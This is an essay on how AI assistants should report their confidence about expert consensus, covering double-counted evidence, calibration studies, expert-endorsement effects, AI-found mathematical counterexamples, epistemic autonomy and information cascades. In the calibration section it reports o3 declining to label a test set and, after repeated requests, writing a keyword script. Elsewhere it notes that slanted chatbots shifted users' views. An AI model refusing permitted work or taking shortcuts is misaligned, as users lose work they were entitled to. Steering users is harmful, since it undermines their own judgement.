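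As a result, a model can confidently give an outdated answer. In July 2026 a mathematician working with an Anthropic model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, describes asking Claude a couple of days later whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture. Claude objected to the question because "no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has been found", a statement that was accurate in anything written before July. Claude offered to look into the claim if Cook had a source, and it could probably have checked the counterexample itself if given the formula.

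When a model writes out its reasoning, its answer is more likely to depend on the evidence, though it can still write out reasons for a conclusion it would have given anyway. If the reasoning includes an economist's argument, the tenant will find it hard to tell whether the model assessed the argument or merely recalled it.

### Two beliefs to keep apart

People have the same problem when they discuss a question with others who have read the same experts. *Independent impressions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests terms for it, which it credits to earlier posts such as *Naming beliefs*. A person's independent impression is what she would believe if she gave no weight to the fact that others believe it. She can still use any of their reasons that she knows, but she does not defer to their authority. Her all-things-considered belief also takes into account what others think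 and how much she trusts their judgement.

The post recommends that people keep track of both their independent impressions and their all-things-considered beliefs, and always make clear which they are stating. They should be willing to state an independent impression even when experts disagree with it, but base decisions on the all-things-considered belief. One purpose is to prevent information cascades, in which people follow earlier speakers and later speakers mistake the growing agreement for growing evidence.

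Some of those who replied doubted that anyone can keep the two apart for long. One suggested that people who are useful mainly for the opinions they share should focus on direct evidence and partly ignore what others think, even though this makes their beliefs a worse guide for their own decisions. An AI assistant has a stronger reason than most people to do this when a user has already heard from the experts. A user who hasn't, and who must act on the answer, needs the assistant's all-things-considered belief.

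Counting the same evidence twice can make a large difference. Suppose the economists' agreement favours the rent-control claim by 9 to 1, so that a tenant who starts from even odds should be 90% sure. She asks an assistant, which has no evidence beyond the economists' agreement and tells her that it is also 90% sure. If she treats its answer as separate evidence worth another 9 to 1, she multiplies the two, gets 81 to 1, and becomes about 99% sure. She now puts the chance that the claim is wrong at 1 in 82, when it is still 1 in 10.

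Now suppose the assistant has analysed rental records from her city that no economist has studied, and they are 3 to 1 evidence against the claim. Starting from even odds, its independent impression is 1 to 3, or 25%. Its all-things-considered belief combines both pieces of evidence, which gives odds of 9 to 3, or 75%.

If the assistant reports only the 75%, a tenant who already knows what economists think may multiply again, reach 27 to 1, and end up 96% sure. If it reports only the 25%, she can combine it correctly with the economists' 9 to 1, but a tenant who has never heard of the economists will be badly misled. An answer that gives both would avoid either mistake:

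"Most economists think rent control doesn't improve supply, and their view alone would make me about 90% sure of that. I also looked at your city's rental records, which alone would make me only about 25% sure. Taking both into account, I'd say 75%."

Without a check, the honest version is shorter: "I'm going by the economists here and haven't tested it myself."

A developer could estimate a figure such as 3 to 1 by running the same kind of check on claims already known to be true or false. If the check rejects 60% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones, a rejection counts 3 to 1 against a claim. The check then passes 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones, so a pass counts 2 to 1 in favour. "I checked, and I agree" would therefore raise the tenant's confidence from 90% to about 95%. A check that passed true and false claims equally often would provide no evidence, however thorough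 it looked.

The multiplication also assumes that the check brings in new evidence. If the assistant instead found a mistake in the data all the economists had used, their agreement would no longer be worth 9 to 1, and the assistant would have to lower that number before multiplying.

### Can models tell how sure the experts are?

Reporting a consensus well requires an accurate sense of how confident the experts are. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested models on this with ClimateX, a set of 8,094 statements from the IPCC's sixth assessment report. They removed the confidence level the IPCC had given each statement and asked models to identify it as low, medium, high or very high. They used 300 statements for testing.

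| Who or what chose the level | Matches with the IPCC |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search | 89.3% |
| A small language model trained on the other ClimateX statements | 53.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro without search | 48.7% |
| GPT-4o | 44.0% |
| o3, using a keyword script | 40.7% |
| Three college-educated non-experts | 36.2% |
| Random guessing | 25% |

o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, declined to label all 300 statements. After repeated requests, it wrote a short program that assigned labels by looking for particular words, choosing "high" for a sentence containing "very likely" and "medium" for one containing "suggest". The program scored higher than the human volunteers. A model may therefore be able to score in the low forties without any knowledge of the climate, just by recognising how cautiously scientists word their claims.

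Nearly all the models overestimated the experts' confidence, particularly for statements that the IPCC had rated low or medium confidence. An assistant with that bias would make the drought finding sound firmer than the IPCC does, but the bias would not show in its answer on warming itself.

More reasoning didn't reliably help. With no written reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, matched 41.7% of the labels. Its accuracy rose to 45.0% with 64 to 192 tokens of reasoning, fell to 35.7% with 768, and returned to 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. Its overconfidence grew from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% at 384 tokens. Lacombe and colleagues found a similar pattern with a list of 1,053 possible causes of cancer that an international agency had classified by strength of evidence. Accuracy on that list fell from 66.9% to 62.4% as soon as the model began to reason.

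On 300 statements, a three-point gain could easily be chance, though a nine-point drop is harder to dismiss. Lacombe and colleagues varied the length of reasoning in only one model, which newer ones have since overtaken, so the pattern may not hold today. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that longer reasoning gives a model a better sense of how sure to be.

The jump to 89.3% with search is the most useful result for a developer, but it isn't evidence of judgement. The statements come from published reports that give the confidence level in brackets at the end of each sentence, so a search can find the answer. The models may also have seen the reports in training, as Lacombe and colleagues acknowledge. More fundamentally, ClimateX is scored on the assumption that the IPCC's rating is correct. A perfect score would show that a model reports the panel's confidence accurately, but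 a model would lose a mark for correctly recognising that the panel had rated a finding too highly.

### When an expert endorses the wrong answer

A model with an independent impression should be able to keep it when told that an expert disagrees. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested 11 openly available models on multiple-choice questions from four collections, one in mathematics, one in law and two in medicine. They gave each model every question nine times, once alone and eight times followed by a line such as "A professor thinks the answer is B." The line endorsed either the right answer or a wrong one, and the person cited had one of four levels of expertise. In medicine, these ranged from a first-year student to a board-certified physician.

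The models generally gave more weight to the more senior endorsers. On one of the medical collections, an eight-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 54.3% of questions right on its own. A wrong answer from a first-year student cost it 1.9 percentage points, while a wrong answer from a physician cost it 35.6, leaving it right on 18.7%. It also became more confident, in the sense that its probabilities were more concentrated on a single option. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning fell from 69.5% to 31.6% under the same treatment. (Pressure from the user's own opinions is a related problem that needs tests of its own.)

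Deferring to a physician can make the model more accurate. The DeepSeek model scored 92.4% when the physician endorsed the right answer and 18.7% when she endorsed a wrong one. At those rates, listening to her improves its accuracy as long as she is right more than about 48% of the time. Real physicians should do better than that on exam questions, so the model's answer after hearing from one is often an improvement as an all-things-considered belief.

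But the user then has very little reason to treat the model's agreement as a second opinion. Suppose the physician is right 90% of the time, and that whenever her wrong answer causes the model to err, it picks the option she endorsed. The model would then agree with her 92.4% of the time when she is right and 81.3% of the time when she is wrong. Its agreement would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.14, which would raise the user's credence that she is right from 90% to 91%.

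Mammen and colleagues also reduced the effect. They measured how a model's internal activity differed between answers written in the style of an expert and answers written in the style of a novice. Subtracting that difference while the model worked brought its accuracy back towards the level it had reached alone. So the models seem to represent expertise itself, not just react to words like "professor".

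None of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. The leading models probably have far more, and may behave differently. Mammen and colleagues also read the probabilities of the answer options directly instead of letting the models write out a solution. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves when it works through a problem before answering, even though four of the eleven were designed to do so.

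A developer can borrow part of the design by asking the model once before mentioning any expert and again afterwards, then comparing the answers. The comparison is less informative for a well-known consensus view, because the model learned the experts' opinion in training, and leaving it out of the question doesn't remove it.

### Cases where the model could check for itself

In mathematics a model can sometimes settle a question with a proof, which makes everyone's opinion irrelevant, including its own. OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made about the unit distance problem, which he posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give *n* − 1 pairs and a simple square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős found a finer grid for which the number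 grows slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement could do substantially better, meaning that the number of pairs is at most *n* raised to a power that approaches 1 as *n* grows. The model showed that for infinitely many values of *n* the power can stay above 1 by a fixed amount, and the mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that this amount can be 0.014.

Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, checked and simplified the proof. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) write in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* that "perhaps most experts" had believed the conjecture. Noga Alon calls this the common belief. Timothy Gowers recalls that he gave the conjecture only a small chance of being false, and he thinks most others did too. He says it never occurred to him to try to disprove it. Nobody seems to have polled the field, but a poll would have included these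 mathematicians.

Their reasons did not justify such strong agreement. Gowers had been persuaded by a related conjecture, about the number of different distances between points, which would follow from the unit distance conjecture. Mathematicians had already proved the related conjecture, so he expected the unit distance conjecture to turn out to be true as well. But it could have been false and still had a true consequence. Others had shown that the unit distance conjecture holds for most alternative ways of measuring distance, but that did not settle whether it holds for the ordinary way.

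Nobody had found a better arrangement in eighty years, but how strongly that supported the conjecture depends on how many people had looked. If a serious search has a 5% chance of finding a counterexample that exists, ten independent failures favour the conjecture by only about 1.7 to 1, while a hundred favour it by almost 170 to 1. Thomas Bloom thinks most of the effort went into trying to prove the conjecture, partly because Erdős was so consistent in believing it. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard likewise says that this belief probably held people back. The consensus had discouraged people from looking for a counterexample.

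A model has time to do that work. Gowers points out that wasting time is much less of a concern for AI systems than for mathematicians, so the systems can try hard to prove statements that look unlikely. The disproof came from a general-purpose model rather than one built for mathematics, which OpenAI was testing on a collection of Erdős's problems. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a later run in which a system based on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, with no internet access, found the disproof's central approach after 15 rounds of exploration.

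The Jacobian conjecture, which Claude told Cook was still open, is a different kind of case. It concerns maps built from polynomials that take each point in a space to another point. The conjecture, from 1939, is that if such a map can be undone near every point, it can be undone everywhere, by another polynomial map. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a map in three dimensions for which this fails:

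*F*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = ( (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*), *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*), 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z* )

Anyone can check the decisive step with pen and paper. At the point (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing *x* or *y* vanishes and the map gives (−1/4, 0, 0). At (1, −3/2, 13/2), the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16, which is also −1/4, and the other two are again zero. The map sends both points to the same place, so nobody can undo it as a whole. Showing that it can be undone near every point takes some routine calculus. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls the verification extremely quick, although a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked it with the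 proof checker Isabelle and dated their work the day of Alpöge's announcement.

However, this result did not overturn a consensus. A Harvard course page, *Keller Jacobian Conjecture*, quotes a 2015 book saying that mathematicians widely believed the conjecture in two dimensions but suspected it was false in higher ones. In early 2024, Wikipedia's *Jacobian conjecture* reported no compelling reason to believe the conjecture and no compelling evidence for those suspicions. The two-dimensional case, where there was something like a consensus, is still open. An assistant that cited the Jacobian result as proof that AI had refuted the experts would misstate what the experts believed.

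What a model finds can also depend on what someone tells it to expect. *Small Counterexamples to the Gaussian Moments Conjecture* (2026) recounts how ChatGPT, told that the Jacobian conjecture had been disproved and asked whether a related conjecture might also have a small counterexample, found one without further help. Gowers similarly writes that the hint "look for a counterexample" would have been especially valuable to people working on the unit distance problem, because experts thought such a search so unlikely to succeed. A developer who wants a model's independent impression should therefore have it look for evidence on both sides rather than just ask it whether the consensus is right.

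### Which questions allow a check

A mathematical proof or counterexample is hard to find but comparatively easy to verify, and few other subjects have results that are as easy to check. Software comes close, because a model can run a program to see whether it works. A model can also redo a published calculation or reanalyse data that researchers have released. Elsewhere it usually has to trust someone's measurements, and it can't repeat a clinical trial or find out what a city would have looked like without rent control.

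With the right tools, a model could download temperature records and confirm for itself that the world has warmed. It would be harder to confirm that human activity is the cause, but the model could compare the measured pattern of warming with what greenhouse gases should produce. It would still depend on other people's thermometers and satellites. It could check less of the drought finding, because long records of soil moisture are scarce and much of the evidence comes from simulations. For rent control, a model could reanalyse the data behind the San Francisco study, or look for a city that the reviews had missed. Either would tell the tenant more than "I agree" does, especially if the assistant showed her what it had found.

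The slavery claim can't be checked that way. A model's agreement with it is very weak evidence, because a model trained only on ancient Athenian writings would probably have defended slavery.

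## Leaving users able to judge for themselves

An assistant could give the tenant an accurate answer about rent control and still leave her no better at thinking about it, if she learns only the conclusion. One argument for muted agreement is that it protects epistemic autonomy, a person's ability to form beliefs through her own reasoning and choice of sources. To judge this argument, a developer has to know what that ability consists of, and philosophers disagree about that.

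### Relying on others without giving up judgement

On the most demanding view, an autonomous person takes nobody's word for anything. Matheson and Lougheed, in their *Introduction* to a collection of essays on the subject, find this ideal in Elizabeth Fricker's work. Fricker herself rejected it because she thought anyone who tried to live that way would be paranoid or irrational. Under this ideal, the tenant could have no opinion about rent control, because she can't count a city's rental homes herself.

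Other definitions of autonomy allow people to rely on others. For Sandy Goldberg, an autonomous person bases her judgements on reasons whose importance she appreciates and which she could explain if asked. Thomas Scanlon lets her rely on someone else's judgement as long as she can say why it is likely to be right and weighs it against contrary evidence. A tenant who can only repeat "economists think it doesn't work" fails Goldberg's test. She might pass Scanlon's if she knows why economists would be in a position to know and what evidence there is against their view.

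The philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further and argues that deferring to a reliable source can be a way of exercising autonomy. Zagzebski (2014) explains in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* that someone who thinks carefully about how to reach the truth will sometimes conclude that another person is more likely to reach it. In Zagzebski's view, she should then take that person's belief pre-emptively, letting it replace her own reasons instead of adding to them. Zagzebski counts even a satnav as a kind of authority, although she thinks authority between people also involves a trust that devices can't share in.

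Her main support is the track-record argument, which *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) traces to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose the tenant gets 60% of yes-or-no questions about housing right, an assistant gets 90% right, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 42% of questions, and the assistant will be right in six out of seven of those disagreements. If the tenant always defers to the assistant, her accuracy will be 90%. If she overrules it in one in five disagreements, chosen at random, her accuracy will fall to 84%.

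Arnon Keren objected that a person can also suspend judgement. Zagzebski replied that the source can too, by saying that the evidence is inconclusive, and that the person still does best to follow the source. This reply works only if the source calls the evidence inconclusive when it is, and only then. An assistant that mirrors every consensus never calls the evidence inconclusive, and one that gives uniform lukewarm agreement sounds equally unsure of everything.

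Critics of pre-emption think that a person's own reasons still count. Jäger points out that authorities don't know everything, and Katherine Dormandy argues that a source's opinion supports a belief better when the person also has a good reason of their own. Jennifer Lackey worries about people who grew up among extremists and chose their authorities accordingly. Under pre-emption, they would have to set aside the reasons that might lead them out of extremism.

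The tenant's case shows that Zagzebski and Dormandy can both be right. When the tenant's own view matches the assistant's, the shared answer is 93% likely to be true. When the two differ, the assistant's answer is still 86% likely to be true, so she should accept it either way, as Zagzebski recommends. If she discarded her own view, as pre-emption requires, she would get just as many answers right, but she would be 90% sure of every one and would not know which most needed a second look.

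A good source can also do more than pass on beliefs. Jäger describes a "Socratic" authority who, perhaps without knowing the answer, introduces people to new reasons and helps them weigh the ones they already have. Even Zagzebski accepts that nobody can gain moral understanding just by being told, though other people can help.

Philosophers have begun to apply this debate to AI. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks some AI systems are authorities in areas where they reliably outperform their users. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise. Lange still rejects pre-emption for AI. People may assume that a system with a good record has already considered everything they know, and he thinks such systems give few signs of trouble, such as hesitation. (That fits an image classifier better than a current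 assistant, which can hedge and explain itself.) He would have users defer by default but hold back in four situations:

- the question falls outside the area in which the system has proved reliable;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the system has probably not considered.

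If the tenant knows that her city plans to exempt new buildings, she may be in the last situation. She can find out only if the assistant tells her what it based its answer on.

### The case for leaving room for doubt

A tenant who hears an unqualified "no" has little reason to look further, whereas "that seems to be right" leaves the question open. She might read an economist or two, talk to a neighbour in a rent-controlled flat, and form a view she can defend. Even if she agrees with the economists, she now has reasons of her own, as Goldberg's definition requires.

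Matheson, in *Why Think for Yourself?*, explains what she would gain, even on questions where experts agree. She would understand the answer as well as know it, and she could respond better to new evidence. In one of his examples, Bill believes that butter is healthier than margarine because a reliable source told him so. He then hears that a certain group of studies was badly flawed. Since he doesn't know which studies his source relied on, he can't tell whether to change his mind. A tenant who knows only the economists' verdict would be just as stuck if someone found an error in the San Francisco data. (Dellsén, in *We Owe It to Others to Think for Ourselves*, thinks the reason to do this work lies in its value to the group, not to the person who does it.)

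Another of Matheson's examples shows a case where the argument for muted agreement fails. Carl knows climate scientists agree that human activity is warming the climate, and he wants to understand why. He reads books and papers but can't follow the statistics. He still learns what the debate is about, and he believes the scientists throughout. Knowing the answer doesn't stop him from looking for the reasons, so an assistant need not sound unsure to encourage someone like him. It could say plainly that human activity is warming the climate and offer to take him through the evidence.

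A muted answer also influences what the user believes. Suppose the assistant's credence in human-caused warming is 0.99, but it says "that seems to be right" and the user comes away with a credence of 0.8. She is now 19 percentage points less confident than the assistant. If the same words also leave her at 0.8 on the drought finding, and the assistant's credence there is 0.8, they have not misled her. Using the same lukewarm wording for every consensus view therefore misleads users most about the best-supported claims.

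Philosophers use the term epistemic paternalism for controlling the evidence another person receives in order to improve her beliefs. Matheson and Lougheed give the example of a judge who keeps prejudicial evidence from a jury. An assistant that conceals how sure it is, so that the user will think harder, does something similar. The aim is to support her autonomy, but she doesn't know about the concealment, whereas jurors know that courts exclude some evidence.

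Goldberg and Scanlon ask for reasons and grounds for trusting a source, and a muted tone supplies neither. The answer "No, and 12 of the 16 studies in a recent review found that supply fell" is firmer than "That seems to be right," and it gives the tenant something to look up or dispute.

The reasons an assistant gives can also steer people. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had 336 people discuss US defence spending with one of three chatbots. All three used the same facts, but one framed them to favour a cut, one to favour an increase, and one neutrally. On average, people who talked to the slanted chatbots shifted their spending preferences in the direction of the framing. An assistant that gives its reasons therefore has to choose and present them fairly, or it will pressure users in a different way.

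Many users can't check a claim however much time they have. A parent who asks whether vaccines cause autism can't run a study and may not be able to judge one. The answer "It seems that they don't" might give her the false impression that there is a one-in-ten chance that they do, and a careful parent could reasonably put off the measles vaccine because of it. The farmer is in a similar position with the drought finding, except that a confident answer would mislead her. Both have to rely on what other people know, so both need to be told how strong the evidence is.

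Users who can check lose something too, because an assistant that hedges everywhere doesn't show them which answers most deserve an afternoon's reading.

### What conversations do to people's beliefs

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experimental test of a muted tone. Each of 304 American adults judged 24 claims, half factual and half matters of opinion. They rated each claim on a slider from 0 to 100%, read an AI's reply, and set the slider again. The researchers had a language model rewrite neutral replies to sound either hedged, with phrases such as "I'm not sure", or assertive, with words such as "undoubtedly". The rewriting was meant to leave the content unchanged. The researchers also varied how detailed the replies were.

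Neutral and assertive replies moved people towards the AI's position more than hedged ones did. Neutral replies were the most likely to get people to switch sides, and the largest changes overall followed replies that were both neutral and detailed. People were more likely to move away from the AI's position after hedged replies.

Hedging reduced the AI's influence, but this does little to support muted agreement. The AI was always right on the factual claims, and people's accuracy on them rose from 63.3% to 80.0% after they read its replies, so resisting its influence generally meant keeping a mistake. Some of the resistance also came from misreading the AI's position, which is not an exercise of autonomy. People moved away from the position the AI had taken in 19.3% of all responses, but away from the position they thought it had taken in only 12.2%.

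The hedges in this experiment were also stronger than "that seems to be right", since they included "I cannot provide a definitive answer". And participants had to commit to a number before seeing the AI's reply, while a tenant who asks a question usually hasn't committed to an answer first.

People who hear good reasons should sometimes change their minds, so less influence is not always better. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) tries to distinguish good influence from bad by comparing AI conversations with deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens state their opinions before and after they read balanced briefing materials, discuss the issues in small groups and question experts who disagree. Hewitt and colleagues argue that this process preserves autonomy because people change their minds mainly by recognising reasons they accept.

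In one experiment, 4,088 Americans each had a conversation with one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three quarters discussed policy, covering 65 proposals in all, and the rest discussed travel as a control. In the policy conversations, people's answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for questions about US politics and 1.30 points for questions about AI chatbots. About 44% said the conversation had changed their views.

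Average opinion on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as in four earlier deliberative polls. Hewitt and colleagues found no such pattern among those who had talked about travel. The average gap between Democrats and Republicans had narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls, but it hardly changed after the AI conversations. The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they can't confirm this with their data.

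The match in direction is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that users judged for themselves. Someone can reach the same opinion by weighing the arguments or by trusting the model, and Hewitt and colleagues caution that similar shifts need not have similar causes. In their comparison of six models, participants rated GPT-5 lower than the others on most qualities, yet all six changed opinions by similar amounts. So developers can't rely on users' ratings of a conversation to show how far it influenced them.

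An assistant could also prompt people to think by arguing with them. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 students talked with a chatbot about whether economic growth helps protect the environment. The chatbot, which was based on GPT-3.5, an old model, always disagreed with the student, always agreed, or gave one argument on each side.

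| Chatbot | Students | Changed their opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 31% |
| Opposing | 27 | 59% |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 33% |

Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant. A third of the students changed their opinion (including from "agree" to "not sure") even when the chatbot agreed with everything they said, so much of the change can't be due to opposition. Students trusted the opposing chatbot less, but they often said it reasoned well, and some said it had made them reconsider. The balanced chatbot is the closest of the three to a lukewarm assistant, but it gave arguments for both sides rather than agreeing weakly with one.

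Of these experiments, only the one by Wu and colleagues varied the stated confidence of an answer while trying to hold its content fixed. None of them measured whether people who get a muted answer end up better able to explain and defend their view, which is what the autonomy argument predicts. Wu and colleagues do cite earlier research in which people were more likely to check an answer that contained words such as "I'm not sure". That supports the claim that doubt leads people to look further, but not the claim that they understand more as a result.

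### Verdict first or evidence first

If the tenant asks whether rent control improves supply, the assistant should give its judgement. It is harder to know what to do when she hasn't asked, for example when she wants help with a leaflet that promises rent control will add affordable homes. In *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), the research organisation Forethought drafted what it calls very tentative rules for such cases. An assistant should raise a point if a person with integrity would feel they ought to mention it, and should say openly that it is separate from what the user asked. It should hold back if the tenant would probably find the point preachy or irrelevant. When it disagrees, it should say so, give its reason and move on.

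Under these rules, the assistant should tell her that most studies found a fall in supply, and then help with the leaflet. If it has only deferred to the economists, it has less reason to add that it agrees with them, because she might count their opinion twice.

Whether her city should adopt rent control is a different question, because the answer depends partly on whose interests matter most. Developers' rules against promoting opinions to millions of people apply more strongly here. The assistant can explain who would gain and who would lose, and withhold any view of its own until she asks. If it then gives one, it should say which priorities that view depends on.

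The assistant must also decide whether to give its verdict or its evidence first. Starting with the evidence makes sense when the user has time and wants to make up her own mind. The IPCC's advice that authors write down their own assessments first has a similar purpose. The tenant's agreement raised the probability of the assistant's answer from 90% to 93% only because she had reached her view independently. If she reads the verdict first, her view may just repeat the assistant's.

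An assistant should give its verdict first when the user has to act soon or can't assess the evidence. It should do the same when the evidence is overwhelming, because the order can suggest how open a question is. Beginning with the arguments for and against slavery, for example, would imply that there was something to decide. None of the experiments above varied the order, so these recommendations rest on reasoning about users' independence, not on measured effects.

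Suppose the tenant will vote on a rent cap in a month and asks whether it would improve the supply of affordable housing. The assistant could reply:

"In a review of 16 studies of how rent control affects the supply of rental homes, twelve found a fall, three found no effect and one found a rise. The usual explanation is that some owners sell their flats or move into them instead of letting them, which happened in San Francisco. But 56 of 65 studies found that rents fell in the controlled homes, so tenants who already have one often gain. If your city's plan exempts new buildings, these results may be less relevant to it. For an ordinary cap, I think there's about a 90% chance that supply wouldn't improve, and most economists also think it wouldn't."

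If the polls close in an hour, she needs a shorter answer that starts with the conclusion: "Probably not. Most studies found that supply fell, though tenants already in rent-controlled flats often pay less. If the plan exempts new buildings, I'm less sure."

Both replies express about the same confidence. The longer one lets her form a view before she reads the assistant's, but it still has to include a verdict, because she asked for one.

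## Whether one assistant makes many people's opinions alike

Suppose a city holds a referendum on rent control, and 1,001 tenants each ask a different adviser whether rent control would improve the housing supply. Each adviser is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. About a hundred tenants will hear the wrong answer, but the majority will almost certainly hear the right one. If all 1,001 ask the same assistant, which is also right 90% of the time, each tenant still has a 10% chance of hearing the wrong answer, but there is now a 10% chance that they all hear it.

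A shared mistake is also harder to notice. If an adviser misinforms a tenant, her neighbours have probably heard something else, and arguing with them may correct the mistake. If they all asked the same assistant, they may all have heard the same mistake. So a choice of wording that hardly matters in one conversation could matter a good deal across a billion. The danger is homogenization of opinion, a fall in the variety of views across a population.

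Less variety of opinion isn't always bad. Hardly anyone wants more disagreement about slavery. Opinions also become more alike when an AI's reasons and evidence persuade people to give up a conspiracy theory, as in the experiments in *Just the Facts* (2026). As with experts, agreement is harmful when it would have formed regardless of the evidence.

People seem to trust an AI almost as much on questions of value as on questions of fact, even though questions of value may have no right answer to converge on. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, people's agreement with the AI rose by 16.7 percentage points on factual claims and 15.2 on matters of opinion.

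### How sensible people agree on a mistake

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, explained how a crowd of perfectly rational people can settle on a false view. For example, tenants might decide one after another whether rent control improves supply. Each has one piece of private evidence that points to the right answer 60% of the time. She can see what everyone before her decided, but not their evidence. If the evidence she knows about is evenly balanced, she goes by her own.

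In the simplest form of information cascade, the first tenant follows her own evidence. The second does too, because if her evidence conflicts with the first tenant's, the two cancel out and she goes with her own. If both say "no", the third tenant knows of two pieces of evidence for "no". Even if her own supports "yes", it is outnumbered two to one, so she says "no" whatever she has seen. The fourth tenant therefore learns nothing from her answer and is in the same position she was in, so he says "no", as does everyone after him.

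The first two tenants are both right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Otherwise they disagree, their evidence cancels out, and the next two start afresh. The chance that the cascade, when it comes, is a wrong one is therefore

0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.36) = 0.16 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 31%.

In the 1992 version, tenants whose evidence is balanced toss a coin. This raises the figure to about 37%, because the second tenant's answer no longer reveals what she saw.

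So a tenant far down the line is right 69% of the time, only a little better than the 60% she could have managed alone. But if the first 101 tenants each voted using only their own evidence, the majority would be right about 98% of the time, as with Condorcet's juries. If a million tenants end up agreeing, an outsider who knows how they got there should be 69% sure that they are right.

A widely used assistant could make this worse by speaking first. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of later research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) consider a first speaker who is only slightly more reliable than everyone else. If she is right 61% of the time, the second person defers to her, and so does everyone after that, so the whole population is right 61% of the time instead of 69%. An assistant that is right 90% of the time would leave people better off than the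 original cascade did, but their own evidence would still go unused, so they would never be right more than 90% of the time. According to the Talmud, the judges of the ancient Hebrew high court avoided this problem by voting in reverse order of seniority. An assistant does much the same when it asks for the user's view before giving its own.

### What stated confidence would change

Suppose an assistant has read what a million of these tenants decided. It could answer, "I'm about 69% sure that it doesn't improve supply. Nearly everyone says it doesn't, but almost all of them were following the first few." That would be better than just saying, "No, it doesn't improve supply."

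A tenant whose own evidence points the other way should still side with the crowd, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Stating the confidence therefore makes the cascade easier to end but doesn't end it. If someone publishes a new finding against the crowd's view that is only as strong as one tenant's evidence, the balance falls from two pieces to one. The next tenant with contrary evidence then has a tie and follows her own. A tenant who had mistaken a million verdicts for a million pieces of evidence would have ignored the finding.

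To make the answer itself more accurate, the assistant has to pass on evidence. It could ask each user what she had found before telling her anything, and report the running total: "Of 101 people who checked for themselves, 60 found that supply hadn't improved." Each user would then add evidence, and the total would almost always point to the right answer eventually. This works only if people checked for themselves. If forty of them had read the same article, the assistant would be counting that article forty times.

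Bikhchandani and colleagues' survey also covers a case in which people can give a lukewarm answer, "maybe", as well as "yes" and "no", and the penalty for an error grows with the square of its distance from the truth. If "no" is 1, "yes" is 0 and "maybe" is 0.5, a tenant whose evidence is right 60% of the time expects a penalty of 0.4 if she follows it and only 0.25 if she says "maybe". The first tenant therefore says "maybe" whatever her evidence is. Nobody learns anything from her answer, so everyone after her says "maybe" too.

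Finer grades solve the problem. If she can choose among 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, she says "60%" or "40%", and either answer reveals her evidence. The table gives the results for evidence that is right 60% of the time.

| What each tenant can tell the next | How often the line settles on the right side |
|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 69% |
| "Yes", "no" or "maybe" | Never, because everyone says "maybe" |
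| One of six percentages, from 0% to 100% | 84% |
| The evidence itself | Almost always |

People with weaker evidence need a finer scale. When each person's evidence is right only 51% of the time, even a scale with 49 grades does no better than one with three.

The survey is about what people tell one another, but it also applies to an assistant whose answers people repeat. "That seems to be right" is equivalent to "maybe". If users hear it about every consensus view and repeat it, people who later hear it from them can't tell which views had strong evidence.

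### When a better tool makes a group worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a group can make worse decisions after all its members switch to a more accurate tool. In their model, two firms hire in random order, and each picks the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use its own ranking or an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but the same for both firms.

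A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, and only one candidate is good. Each firm's own ranking puts her first 50% of the time, second 25% and third 25%. The algorithm puts her first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire its top two candidates, so one of them hires her 80% of the time.

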